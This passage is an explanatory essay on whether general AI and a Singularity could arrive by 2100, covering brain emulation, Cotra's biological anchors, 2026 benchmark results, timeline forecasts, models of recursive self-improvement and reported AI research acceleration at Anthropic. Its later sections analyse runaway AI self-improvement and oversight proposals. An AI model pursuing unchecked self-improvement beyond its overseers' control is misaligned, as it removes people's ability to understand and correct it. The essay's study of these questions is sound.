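These dates are approximate because respondents had to choose from a list on which 2095 was followed by 2125, 2150, 2200 and "never", so an answer of 2125 could mean any year from about 2110 to 2137. Low response rates may have skewed the sample, although the invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, which gave emulation enthusiasts no special reason to reply. Two of the survey's three authors work for organizations that preserve brains or bodies, and a group that supports such work funded the survey.

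For 2100, the median answers imply a chance of human emulation between 10 and 50 percent, or about 30 percent on a straight line between 2075 and 2125. Sandberg's versions range from less than 25 percent to more than 60 percent. His higher figures assume that scans can be turned into models, which the worm gives some reason to doubt, so an estimate closer to the neuroscientists' seems more reasonable. On that estimate, human emulation by 2100 is a serious possibility, though less likely than not. Asimov Press calls achieving it within a present-day lifetime a "monumental task".

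The median neuroscientist was 90 percent confident of an emulated worm by 2055 and 50 percent confident of an emulated mouse by 2065, so both forecasts can be checked before 2100. If the worm is late, human emulation probably won't arrive this century. General AI could speed up the work if it came first, because it could trace neurons and design experiments much faster than people do, but somebody would still have to slice and scan the brain.

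## Reaching general AI without copying a brain

Building general AI doesn't require scanning a brain, but the brain's computing power is still useful for estimating how much hardware general AI would need. By Carlsmith's estimate of 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s for the brain, a single H100 chip is probably fast enough to run a general AI, though someone still has to find the program.

Carlsmith describes training in machine learning as a way to turn computation and data into software that people wouldn't otherwise know how to write. An estimate of how much computation and data training would need is therefore a partial estimate of how hard it would be to create the software for general AI.

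### Training and running

Language models, like the image classifier ResNet-152, take far more computation to train than to run. A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and training sets its parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. Moonshot AI's technical report *Kimi K2* (2025) describes an open-weight model, meaning one whose parameters anyone can download. It has about 1 trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion of them for each token. Each of those takes one multiplication and one addition, so running the model takes

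2 × 32 × 10<sup>9</sup> = 6.4 × 10<sup>10</sup> FLOP per token.

During training, the computer also has to work out how to change each parameter, which roughly triples the arithmetic. Moonshot used 15.5 trillion tokens, so training took about

6 × 32 × 10<sup>9</sup> × 15.5 × 10<sup>12</sup> ≈ 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.

At its full rated speed, one H100 would need about 95 years to train the model. The chip's arithmetic speed is enough to run the trained model at 15,000 tokens per second, but it has too little memory to hold the model.

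### From the brain to a date

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) uses the brain to estimate when developers could afford to train a "transformative" AI, one that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Transformative AI isn't quite the same as general AI, but the method would work for either.

The simplest estimate treats growing up as the training run. A person takes about 10<sup>9</sup> seconds (32 years) to become fully productive, which at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s comes to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Cotra thought this far too low. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had already trained on as much text as a person could read in 100 lifetimes. She raised the figure a thousandfold, and then about tenfold more because companies had already trained models near the low end of the range without any transformative effect. She was right to reject the original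 figure, since Kimi K2's training took three times as much computation and it isn't a general AI.

She gave more weight to a calculation based on how neural networks learn:

training FLOP = F × H × K × P<sup>α</sup>.

F is the computation the model does to process as much material as a person handles in one second. P is its number of parameters, and the number of training examples it needs, K × P<sup>α</sup>, grows with P. H is the "effective horizon length", the amount of experience needed to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. Predicting the next word gives feedback almost at once, while learning to run a company might take years per example.

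Cotra set F at 10<sup>16</sup>, ten times her estimate for the brain, because she expected human-designed systems to be less efficient. Based on existing networks, she estimated that such a model would have about 3 × 10<sup>14</sup> parameters. With a horizon of 32 seconds, her median estimate was 10<sup>31</sup> FLOP, which implies about 3 × 10<sup>13</sup> training examples.

The last step turns this into a date. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*, Cotra assumed that spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, that the price of computing would halve every 2.5 years, and that better algorithms would halve the requirement every two to three years. Take three years for algorithms, and suppose that a developer could afford 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in 2025. By then, better algorithms would have cut the requirement to about 3 × 10<sup>30</sup>, leaving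 a gap of 12.6 doublings. The three trends together supply

1/2 + 1/2.5 + 1/3 ≈ 1.23 doublings per year,

so the gap closes in about ten years, in 2035.

Cotra did this for six "anchors" and weighted the results.

| Anchor | Assumption | Median training FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training resembles growing up, with the upward adjustments | 10<sup>28</sup> | 5% |
| Short horizon | 1 second to 17 minutes per example | 10<sup>31</sup> | 15% |
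| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes, and years per example | 3 × 10<sup>33</sup> | 10% |
| Medium horizon | 17 minutes to 12 days per example | 3 × 10<sup>34</sup> | 30% |
| Long horizon | 12 days to 32 years per example | 10<sup>38</sup> | 20% |
| Evolution | As much computation as all animal brains since the first neurons | 10<sup>41</sup> | 10% |
| None of these | More than any anchor suggests | – | 10% |

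The evolution estimate multiplies 10<sup>16</sup> seconds by 10<sup>21</sup> animals by 10<sup>4</sup> FLOP/s per animal, assuming the average ancestor was about as complex as a tiny worm. The weighted forecast gave transformative AI a probability of about 8 percent by 2030, 47 percent by 2050 and 78 percent by 2100, with a median of 2052.

### Criticism and revisions

The medians span thirteen orders of magnitude, so the result depends heavily on the weights, which are Cotra's own judgments. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, rejected the whole method because he didn't trust the anchors and expected some new technique to make the calculation irrelevant. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds that no such technique had appeared by 2026 and that progress had kept following measurable trends. But it agrees with Yudkowsky that the 2050s now look too late.

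It attributes most of the error to underestimating how fast algorithms improve. Cotra relied mainly on one study of image classifiers, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 program halved every 16 months, and she assumed slower progress for transformative AI. According to Astral Codex Ten, she expected algorithms to become about 30 percent more efficient each year, but they improved by about 200 percent a year. Over ten years, the first rate gives a 14-fold gain and the second a 59,000-fold gain. If algorithms improve at the faster rate and the computation used for training grows 3.6-fold a year, as it recently has, the date in the worked example moves from 2035 to about 2027.

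This correction helps only if the requirement of 10<sup>31</sup> FLOP is about right. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* replies that estimating the requirement was the hard part and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. Nobody will know what it takes to train a general AI until somebody has done it.

A rough upper bound may be enough for a deadline of 2100. Holden Karnofsky defends the method on these grounds in Cold Takes' *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, though he accepts most of the specific criticisms. If hardware doubles in speed only every five years, the largest machine of 2100 will perform about 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP/s, or 10<sup>33</sup> FLOP in a year. That is enough for the lifetime and short-horizon anchors even with the algorithms of 2020. The long-horizon anchor would need algorithms 100,000 times as efficient. Algorithms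 that improve by 30 percent a year could reach that level in 44 years, by 2064, although Cotra's model caps how far they can improve. The evolution anchor would need algorithms 100 million times as efficient.

Cotra has repeatedly brought her own forecast forward. By 2022 her median for transformative AI was 2040. In January 2026 her median forecast was that by the end of the year AI would succeed half the time at software tasks that take a human expert 24 hours. Within about two months, in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), she called her software forecasts "much too conservative" and guessed that the figure would be more than 100 hours.

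### What AI systems can do in 2026

The measure Cotra was predicting comes from METR, which tests AI systems and now employs her. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the 50 percent time horizon at about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026, and METR later estimated at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

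The recent figures are imprecise because METR has few tasks that long. The 95 percent confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Of 19 tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, the model solved 14 at least some of the time but only four reliably.

Cotra suggests that an AI able to do 80-hour tasks might be able to handle much larger projects, because people normally divide those into shorter tasks. She doubts this would work completely, because dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs to understand the whole might itself be a two-month task.

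Progress has been even faster on unfamiliar puzzles. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive games without instructions, so a player has to discover the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the best AI score in March was 0.5 percent. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that Astra scored 62.7 percent in September with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. Astra scored 99.9 percent with a harness that used OpenAI's own tools for managing the model's context.

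The hardest tier of Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark consists of research-level mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. The best score was about 5 percent in July 2025. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that Astra scored 97.6 percent on a corrected set of 43 problems and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. In October, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, but OpenAI warns that the others could contain errors.

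The same systems are much less reliable at open-ended work. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour research tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* says AI still struggles to run a business, and Cotra thinks AI remains worse than human researchers at judgment and creativity.

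This pattern fits her idea of horizon length. A developer can automatically check millions of mathematical answers and use the results for training, but it may take months to learn whether a research question was worth asking or a business decision was wise.

The successes of these systems are more important evidence about feasibility than their failures. The systems solve research-level problems and work out the rules of unfamiliar games without copying a brain. It is now hard to argue that learned programs can only repeat their training data. The failures show only that the method hasn't yet produced everything a human can do.

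### Whether this is already general AI

After Astra's release, the Spanish newspaper Expansión ran an article headlined *AGI has arrived* (2026), referring to artificial general intelligence. The article also reported that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disputed the claim. OpenAI says Astra "saturates" ARC-AGI-3, while the ARC Prize Foundation says it is not claiming that Astra is a general AI.

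Some argue that general AI already exists because a single model now handles law, programming, mathematics and conversation, often better than most people. No human can do all of that, so it seems unfair to disqualify a machine for having weak spots. Others reply that a person who is bad at mathematics can still learn an unfamiliar job over several months, and that this ability is a large part of what makes human intelligence general. Today's models can keep notes, but their parameters normally stay fixed while they work.

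The disagreement is partly about the definition of general AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a system that does most economically valuable work at or above human level across many fields. Such a system could still fail at some kinds of work. If general AI must cover the full range of human intellectual work, the failures in research and business show that it hasn't arrived.

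### A language model and the brain estimates

People read about four words, or roughly five tokens, per second. Generating text at that speed, Kimi K2 uses about 3 × 10<sup>11</sup> FLOP/s, which is about 1/3,000 of 10<sup>15</sup> and well below Carlsmith's range of 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup>. At 100 tokens per second it uses 6 × 10<sup>12</sup> FLOP/s, still slightly below the range. At one byte per parameter or synapse, Kimi K2 takes up about 1 terabyte, while 10<sup>14</sup> synapses would take up 100 terabytes.

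These figures assume two operations per active parameter and leave out the computation needed to refer back to earlier text, which can be substantial in a long document. Stronger open-weight models have also appeared since Kimi K2 was released in 2025. A model with ten times as many active parameters would use about 6 × 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP/s at 100 tokens per second, still less than a tenth of 10<sup>15</sup>.

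The comparison shows that developers could run much larger models than Kimi K2 on existing hardware. If the systems of 2026 fall short of general AI, a lack of computing power to run them is unlikely to be the main reason. The comparison doesn't show that the brain estimates are too high, because Kimi K2 can't do everything a brain does, and the brain's total also covers sight, movement and constant learning. Nor does it show that a general AI must be 3,000 times larger, because the brain may be inefficient. The ratio itself is somewhat arbitrary, since nobody knows how many tokens correspond to a second of human thought, and a model may write thousands of them before it answers a hard question.

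### Forecasts

Forecasters use different definitions, which makes their dates hard to compare.

| Forecast | What has to happen | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, 2026 | AI outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, 2026 | Same | 2047, if before 2100 |
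| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 2116 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | The "first general AI system" meets the site's criteria | 2032 |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) has the forecast most relevant to 2100. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that general AI exists. If that happens, the median expert sees about an even chance of it happening by 2050, which makes the overall chance of general AI by 2050 about 40 percent. The institute says recent benchmark results suggest that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

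The latest large AI Impacts survey that Sarma and colleagues cite dates from 2023, before most of the results described above. Its estimates were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, compared with 2060 and 2164 a year earlier. Sarma and colleagues, whose text was mostly drafted by language models and checked by human researchers, say that occupations come later than tasks because the occupations question also requires economic deployment. But respondents were told to consider feasibility, not adoption, for both questions. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so a machine that could do every task could presumably do every occupation too. The 69-year gap is therefore better evidence that question wording affects answers than that deployment will be slow.

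Forecast dates differ for narrower milestones. The AI Futures Project forecasts when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning an AI so useful that the leading AI company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A system could meet that definition without being a general AI.

The best-known sceptic is the computer scientist Yann LeCun, who in Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026) calls large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He argues that text contains too little information about the physical world, and that a machine needs an internal model of the world to predict the consequences of its actions. In talks he has compared a language model with a four-year-old, who has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerves carry 2 megabytes a second, the child has received about 10<sup>14</sup>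 bytes, roughly as much data as a large language model's training text. This is a reason to train on more than text, and developers already use images and video. It is less clear why a system would need this kind of sensory experience to do a mathematician's work.

Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, said in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* that general AI is about a decade away, partly because models don't keep learning from experience as an employee does. The philosopher Toby Ord expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+", which would weaken any forecast that extrapolates from the past two years.

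These objections apply much more to particular methods and the next few years than to the rest of the century. LeCun is working on a different approach to AI, and Karpathy's ten-year timeline would end in the 2030s.

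## Whether general AI would bring a Singularity

The statistician I. J. Good published the original argument for an intelligence explosion in the mid-1960s. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could outdo any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. In 1993 Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, expected superhuman intelligence within thirty years and thought each new generation of machines would take less time to build than the last.

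Chalmers later split the argument into premises. Combined with Good's and Vinge's claims, it runs roughly like this:

1. People will build general AI.
2. They, or the AI itself, will then build a machine somewhat more intelligent than any human.
3. A more intelligent machine will be better at designing machines, by enough to make the next improvement at least as large as the last, and at least as quickly.
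4. Nothing will stop this process until machines are far more intelligent than people.
5. Machines that intelligent will transform the world past prediction.
6. Therefore, there will be a Singularity.

Chalmers supports the second premise by pointing out that people can extend some methods of building AI. If training a large network produces general AI, training a larger one may produce something better. Brain emulation doesn't have this advantage, because a perfect copy of a person is only as intelligent as the person, though it could think faster on a faster computer.

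The third premise matters most, because machines that design better successors produce an explosion only if the gains don't shrink too quickly. If each machine designs a successor 10 percent more intelligent than itself, then after 50 generations the machines are about 117 times as intelligent as the first, if intelligence can be measured that way. If each gain is instead half the size of the one before (10 percent, 5 percent, 2.5 percent and so on), the total improvement never exceeds about 21 percent.

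The premises also leave open how fast a Singularity would happen and whether it would be bad. Chalmers allows decades for each step after general AI, while Vinge envisioned something much quicker. Philosophical Disquisitions' *The singularity overview and framework* (2012) treats the danger as a separate "unfriendliness thesis", with its own arguments.

### How much general AI changes the odds

Nielsen's three events correspond to parts of this argument. Event A, human-level machines within 100 years, is the first premise with a deadline. Event B, rapid and repeated self-improvement, covers the next three premises, and event C is the transformed world. The person in the earlier example chose 0.8, 0.2 and 0.3, which gave a total probability of 4.8 percent. Suppose this person raises the probability of A to 0.95 after seeing the AI systems of 2026. The total rises to only 5.7 percent, and even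 certainty about A would raise it to just 6 percent. But if they also raised the probability of B from 0.2 to 0.6, the total would be 17 percent. Success in building general AI is therefore weak evidence for a Singularity unless it also shows how well machines can improve themselves.

In *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, Nielsen considers the probability that intelligent machines could bootstrap themselves. He argues that an estimate much below 0.1 would require deep insight into why they can't, and that one much above 0.9 would ignore the chance of a bottleneck nobody has noticed yet. Most objections to a Singularity are attempts to explain why machines can't bootstrap themselves.

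### When improvement runs away

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham et al., 2026) distinguishes a feedback loop from self-sustaining acceleration. A feedback loop exists whenever today's output helps to produce tomorrow's, which has long been true of AI and probably of most technologies. Acceleration is self-sustaining only if AI can keep speeding up progress without any growth in outside inputs, such as human researchers and computing power for training. Cunningham and colleagues derive a condition for this from elasticities, which measure how strongly one quantity responds to a change in another. This condition is in addition to AI doing all AI research, which some writers assume would be enough.

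A simplified version shows what such a condition involves. Let r be the number of times AI's research ability doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of hardware, and that doubling its ability doubles the rate at which it adds research effort. The next doubling of ability needs 2<sup>1/r</sup> times as much effort as the last, but the effort accumulates twice as fast. Each doubling therefore takes

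2<sup>1/r</sup> / 2 = 2<sup>(1/r) − 1</sup>

times as long as the one before. If r is greater than 1, the doublings come faster and faster. If r is less than 1, they slow down. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

| r | Second doubling | Fifth doubling | Time for ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 months | 3 months | 3.3 years |
| 1.2 | 11 months | 8 months | 6.3 years |
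| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 0.8 | 14 months | 2 years | 25 years |
| 0.5 | 2 years | 16 years | 1,023 years |

If r is 2, infinitely many future doublings would take only 3.4 years in total. This is a singularity in the mathematical sense, although physical limits would end the process long before it got there. If r is 0.8, there is no runaway growth, but a thousandfold improvement within 25 years would still be extraordinary.

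Fixed hardware makes it harder for progress to accelerate by itself. Researchers need computers for their experiments, so doubling the researchers' ability might speed up research by much less than a factor of two. If it sped up research by a factor of only 1.4, or half a doubling, r would have to be greater than 2 for progress to accelerate by itself.

### Diminishing returns

In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, the technology writer Ramez Naam says that nothing about neuroscience, computation or philosophy prevents digital minds. But he doubts that they would improve themselves explosively, because hard problems tend to grow faster than the ability to solve them. In chemistry, for example, even the fastest approximate methods take four times as much computation when the number of particles doubles.

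Naam calculates that if designing intelligence is like this, an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could design a successor 40 percent more intelligent than itself. That successor could manage an improvement of only 19 percent, the next one less, and the total improvement would never be more than a doubling.

This calculation assumes that each machine gets the same amount of time and starts from scratch, whereas real researchers build on earlier work. If the effort accumulates, Naam's example is the case where r is 0.5. Intelligence then keeps growing without limit, but each doubling takes twice as long as the last. His conclusion that there would be no takeoff still holds, but he hasn't shown that AI research is this hard.

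Thorstad, who also questions the growth assumptions rather than general AI, points to evidence that ideas get harder to find. Economists have estimated that it took about 18 times as many researchers to keep chip density doubling on schedule in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. This is good evidence of diminishing returns, but it doesn't imply that r is below 1. Density doubled about 21 times over that period while the number of researchers doubled only about four times, which is roughly five doublings of density for each doubling of research effort. If every doubling of chip density had also doubled the ability of the researchers, progress in chip design would have kept accelerating.

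Naam uses Intel to argue the opposite. The company has tens of thousands of people and probably millions of processor cores working to design better processors, which then help design the next ones. This loop helped sustain Moore's law, but each doubling still took roughly the same time. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because better chips did not replace Intel's engineers. A general AI could do the engineers' work too, which would make the loop much stronger.

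There is less evidence about AI research itself. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, a November 2026 Noahpinion essay by the economist Noah Smith, describes work by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas. They find that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of progress costs more than the last. They use an economic model to conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely. Smith writes that the outcome depends on whether the difficulty of finding ideas grows faster than AI's ability to find them.

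In his September 2026 essay *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam estimates that the loop of AI improving AI would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He expects AI to eventually start improving itself without human help, but still to face diminishing returns. He also says he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress.

### Copies, speed and slow experiments

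A general AI would have an advantage over human researchers because its owner could copy it. In Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, Tom Davidson of Forethought says that the top human researchers behind the biggest AI innovations may number only in the double digits, while a company could run thousands or millions of AI researchers. The hardware for this may already exist. If a general AI needs 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s, Colossus 2 has enough arithmetic speed for about a million copies, though memory limits would reduce that number.

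Each copy could also work faster than a person. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Noahpinion quotes, says today's AIs work at about 10 times human speed and never stop for nights or weekends. He concludes that an automated researcher would do roughly 50 times as much work in a week as a human.

But research doesn't consist entirely of thinking and writing code. Suppose a project spends 80 percent of its time on those and 20 percent waiting for experiments to finish. If AI does the first part 50 times faster, the project takes

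0.8/50 + 0.2 = 0.216

of its original time, so it goes only 4.6 times as fast. Even infinitely fast thinking would speed it up only fivefold. Extra copies can't remove this limit by themselves, because they use the same computers that the experiments need.

Automated researchers might find ways to reduce the waiting. They could choose experiments more carefully, test ideas on smaller models, or catch errors before they waste a long training run. Transformer cites a study, based on interviews with AI researchers, that estimated automation could speed up progress by a factor of 2 to 20. In the simple calculation above, with infinitely fast thinking, those figures would mean that projects spend between half and a twentieth of their time on steps AI can't speed up. Davidson thinks even larger effects are possible, up to a thousandfold gain in capabilities in one year.

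Speed and numbers may not be enough if some problems need a different kind of ability. The computer scientist Toby Walsh, a critic of the Singularity, observes that a dog still could not play chess if it thought much faster. He also distinguishes being good at intellectual tasks from being good at improving one's own intelligence. He accepts that machines may become more intelligent than people, but thinks people might have to do much of the hard work of programming them. This is possible, but unlike the dog, which lacks the ability it needs, a general AI can by definition do AI research as well as people do, so a large number of copies would be like a large research community.

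### Critics who doubt general AI itself

Some well-known critics of the Singularity are really objecting to the first premise. In *Three arguments against the singularity* (2011), the science-fiction writer Charles Stross calls human-equivalent AI unlikely. He argues that human intelligence evolved to help a particular kind of animal survive, whereas people who pay for a machine want useful work from it and have no reason to give it human laziness, moods or ambitions. He also thinks society may restrict experiments on conscious machines for ethical reasons. He expects machines with "the intelligence of the serving hand rather than the commanding brain", and he doesn't expect a takeoff, fast or slow.

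However, Stross wants machines that do human-like tasks, understand speech and take hints. If such a machine were a general AI, it could do AI research when told to, even if it had no wishes of its own. His argument is therefore a good one against humanlike personalities in software, but much weaker against an intelligence explosion.

Naam similarly argued in his earlier essay that very little work on strong AI was happening because companies had no incentive to build sentient machines. For example, he thought a self-driving car with opinions about where to go would be a worse product. Since then, companies have spent tens of billions of dollars on systems meant to handle almost any intellectual task, a goal they could pursue without wanting sentience.

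A related objection is that specialized machines will always outcompete general ones, just as a calculator is better than a mathematician at arithmetic. In that case, nobody would build a general AI for work that specialized machines could do. But coordinating many specialized machines is a general skill, and today's leading models are already general-purpose.

In *The Singularity Is Far* (2008), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson considered a Singularity compatible with all known laws of physics, but guessed that human-level AI would take many more centuries or millennia. His doubts were mostly about event A. Yudkowsky replied in a comment that Aaronson was mistaking his ignorance of how to build AI for knowledge that it was far away. He said that powered flight still looked fifty years off or impossible when it was only five years off. The results of 2026 favor Yudkowsky on this point.

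Aaronson also objects to the fifth premise, doubting that advanced AI would be as incomprehensible to people as people are to dogs. Beyond a fairly low threshold, every computer can simulate every other, only more slowly. A machine that thinks 10,000 times as fast as a human might therefore be comprehensible to anyone who could watch it in slow motion. That may be right in principle, but a person would need 27 years to follow one day of the machine's thoughts, so this kind of comprehension would hardly make the world more predictable.

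In *Why we needn't fear the "singularity"* (2015), the biomedical engineer Gerald Loeb argues that brain research keeps revealing more for engineers to replicate. He compares this to astronomy, where the known universe grew much faster than rockets improved. Engineers can put as many transistors on silicon as the brain has neurons, but biologists have discovered that a neuron does far more than a transistor. Loeb allows that the search may eventually end with something like human intelligence. His argument is a reason to expect brain emulation to take longer than enthusiasts think, but it applies much less to systems not modeled on the brain.

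### AI research done by AI in 2026

Until recently, arguments about self-improvement had to rely on analogies. AI companies now have data, but it is hard to interpret. Naam relies mainly on figures from OpenAI, which recorded how often its models completed internal research tasks without human help. The models succeeded on 86 percent of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, and on 80 percent of tasks that would take roughly 15 minutes. On METR's benchmark, Claude Mythos Preview had an 80 percent success rate on tasks that take people three hours. The two sets of tasks differ, but a twelvefold gap in task length suggests that real research is much harder to automate than a benchmark implies.

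According to figures Anthropic published in September, the share of its AI research that Claude "leads" under human supervision rose from less than 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August. Anthropic's own models made these ratings. Naam notes that Claude collaborated on or led more than 90 percent of the work but completed none of it autonomously.

AI can do a growing share of the work without speeding up progress. Anthropic's safety policy therefore has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the threshold has two conditions. The company must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the increase must plausibly come from AI rather than from inputs such as computing power.

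In September, Anthropic had not yet reported a sustained doubling. Its document on Claude Opus 5.5 estimated that progress was at least 1.5 times as fast as before, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, or AI improving AI.) Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, describes how Anthropic's position then changed. Anthropic first wrote in its stock-market prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 9, it said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably didn't meet the threshold. The next day, it said that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones.

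METR published an outside assessment between those two versions of the prospectus, after its researchers spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark results, the rate was 1.9 times as high, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* explains that this amounts to two years of progress at the old rate in a single year.

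METR is confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of it. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that the earlier rate may have been unusually slow. After allowing for such problems, METR puts the true figure between 1.3 and 3. Its researchers saw no major bottleneck likely to stop progress within 12 months, but have little confidence in that finding.

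Outsiders also can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions but said it is "hard to say exactly how much" AI is speeding up the company's research.

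Anthropic's employees estimated in informal polls that its latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence. Still, bottlenecks would produce a large gap between personal and company-wide speed. If AI made half of a project's work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the whole project would go only about 1.8 times as fast.

### Whether the acceleration will compound

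A single measurement of 1.9 times the old rate of progress could reflect the start of an explosion or a one-time increase. Suppose every two years' worth of progress, measured at the old rate, multiplies the rate by another 1.9. The next two years' worth would then take about nine months, the following two about five, and the two after that less than three. The rate would grow without limit in under two years. If the rate instead stays at 1.9, each year will bring 1.9 years' worth of progress for as long as other inputs keep growing as before.

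Cotra, who works for METR but not on this assessment, takes the compounding pattern seriously. She thinks Anthropic has already crossed its threshold and calculates that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The extrapolation is naive because it assumes that each round of improvement will keep making the next one possible.

Earlier accelerations show why this may not happen. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. A new technique can speed up progress without making the next one any easier to find. METR's finding is more worrying because AI, unlike a single invention, may help more with research as it improves.

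However, METR did not find a self-sustaining acceleration as Cunningham and colleagues define it. People at Anthropic still direct the research and mostly use AI as an assistant, and the company's computing power keeps growing. To show that the loop can sustain itself, researchers would have to hold those inputs constant and find that progress still sped up, an experiment no company has tried.

Many experts nevertheless think an intelligence explosion is possible. Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) reports that 23 of 25 AI experts in a 2025 survey said automating AI research could cause one. In September 2026, more than 20 researchers signed the paper *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

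The Israeli news report Srugim's *'מיליוני חוקרים דיגיטליים'* ("Millions of digital researchers") summarizes the signatories' case. If AI becomes expert at AI research, one organization could have the equivalent of millions of top researchers. Progress might then outrun governments' ability to understand it, so the signatories call for regular reporting, independent auditors inside companies, limits on the pace of improvement and emergency plans. Their concern is significant because some of them have access to unpublished results. But they are arguing that governments should prepare for the possibility, which requires much less evidence than showing that it is likely.

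### From better AI research to a transformed world

Even if AI research entered a runaway loop, a Singularity would not necessarily follow immediately. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) questions the common inference that AI will surpass people in every field soon after it automates AI research. Companies have concentrated on coding and AI research, and success there might not carry over to fields where results are harder to check, such as government policy. Patel thinks AI research is enough like mathematics for AI to master it by practicing on problems with checkable answers. If he is right, AI research could be one of the first fields to accelerate, while fields that depend on slow feedback from the world lag behind.

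The world could also change beyond recognition without an intelligence explosion. Smith argues that AI will soon be superhuman in most fields at its present rate of progress, so faster progress might make little practical difference. He compares this with electrification, where each use spread quickly once it became worth the money. Many such changes in a short time could be as disruptive as an explosion.

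If Nielsen's event C can happen without B, his formula gives only the probability that rapid self-improvement transforms the world. A forecaster could therefore consistently give a Singularity a 5 percent chance and a transformed world an 80 percent chance. The Center on Long-Term Risk's "soft takeoff" is a forecast of this kind, and it doesn't require r to be greater than 1.
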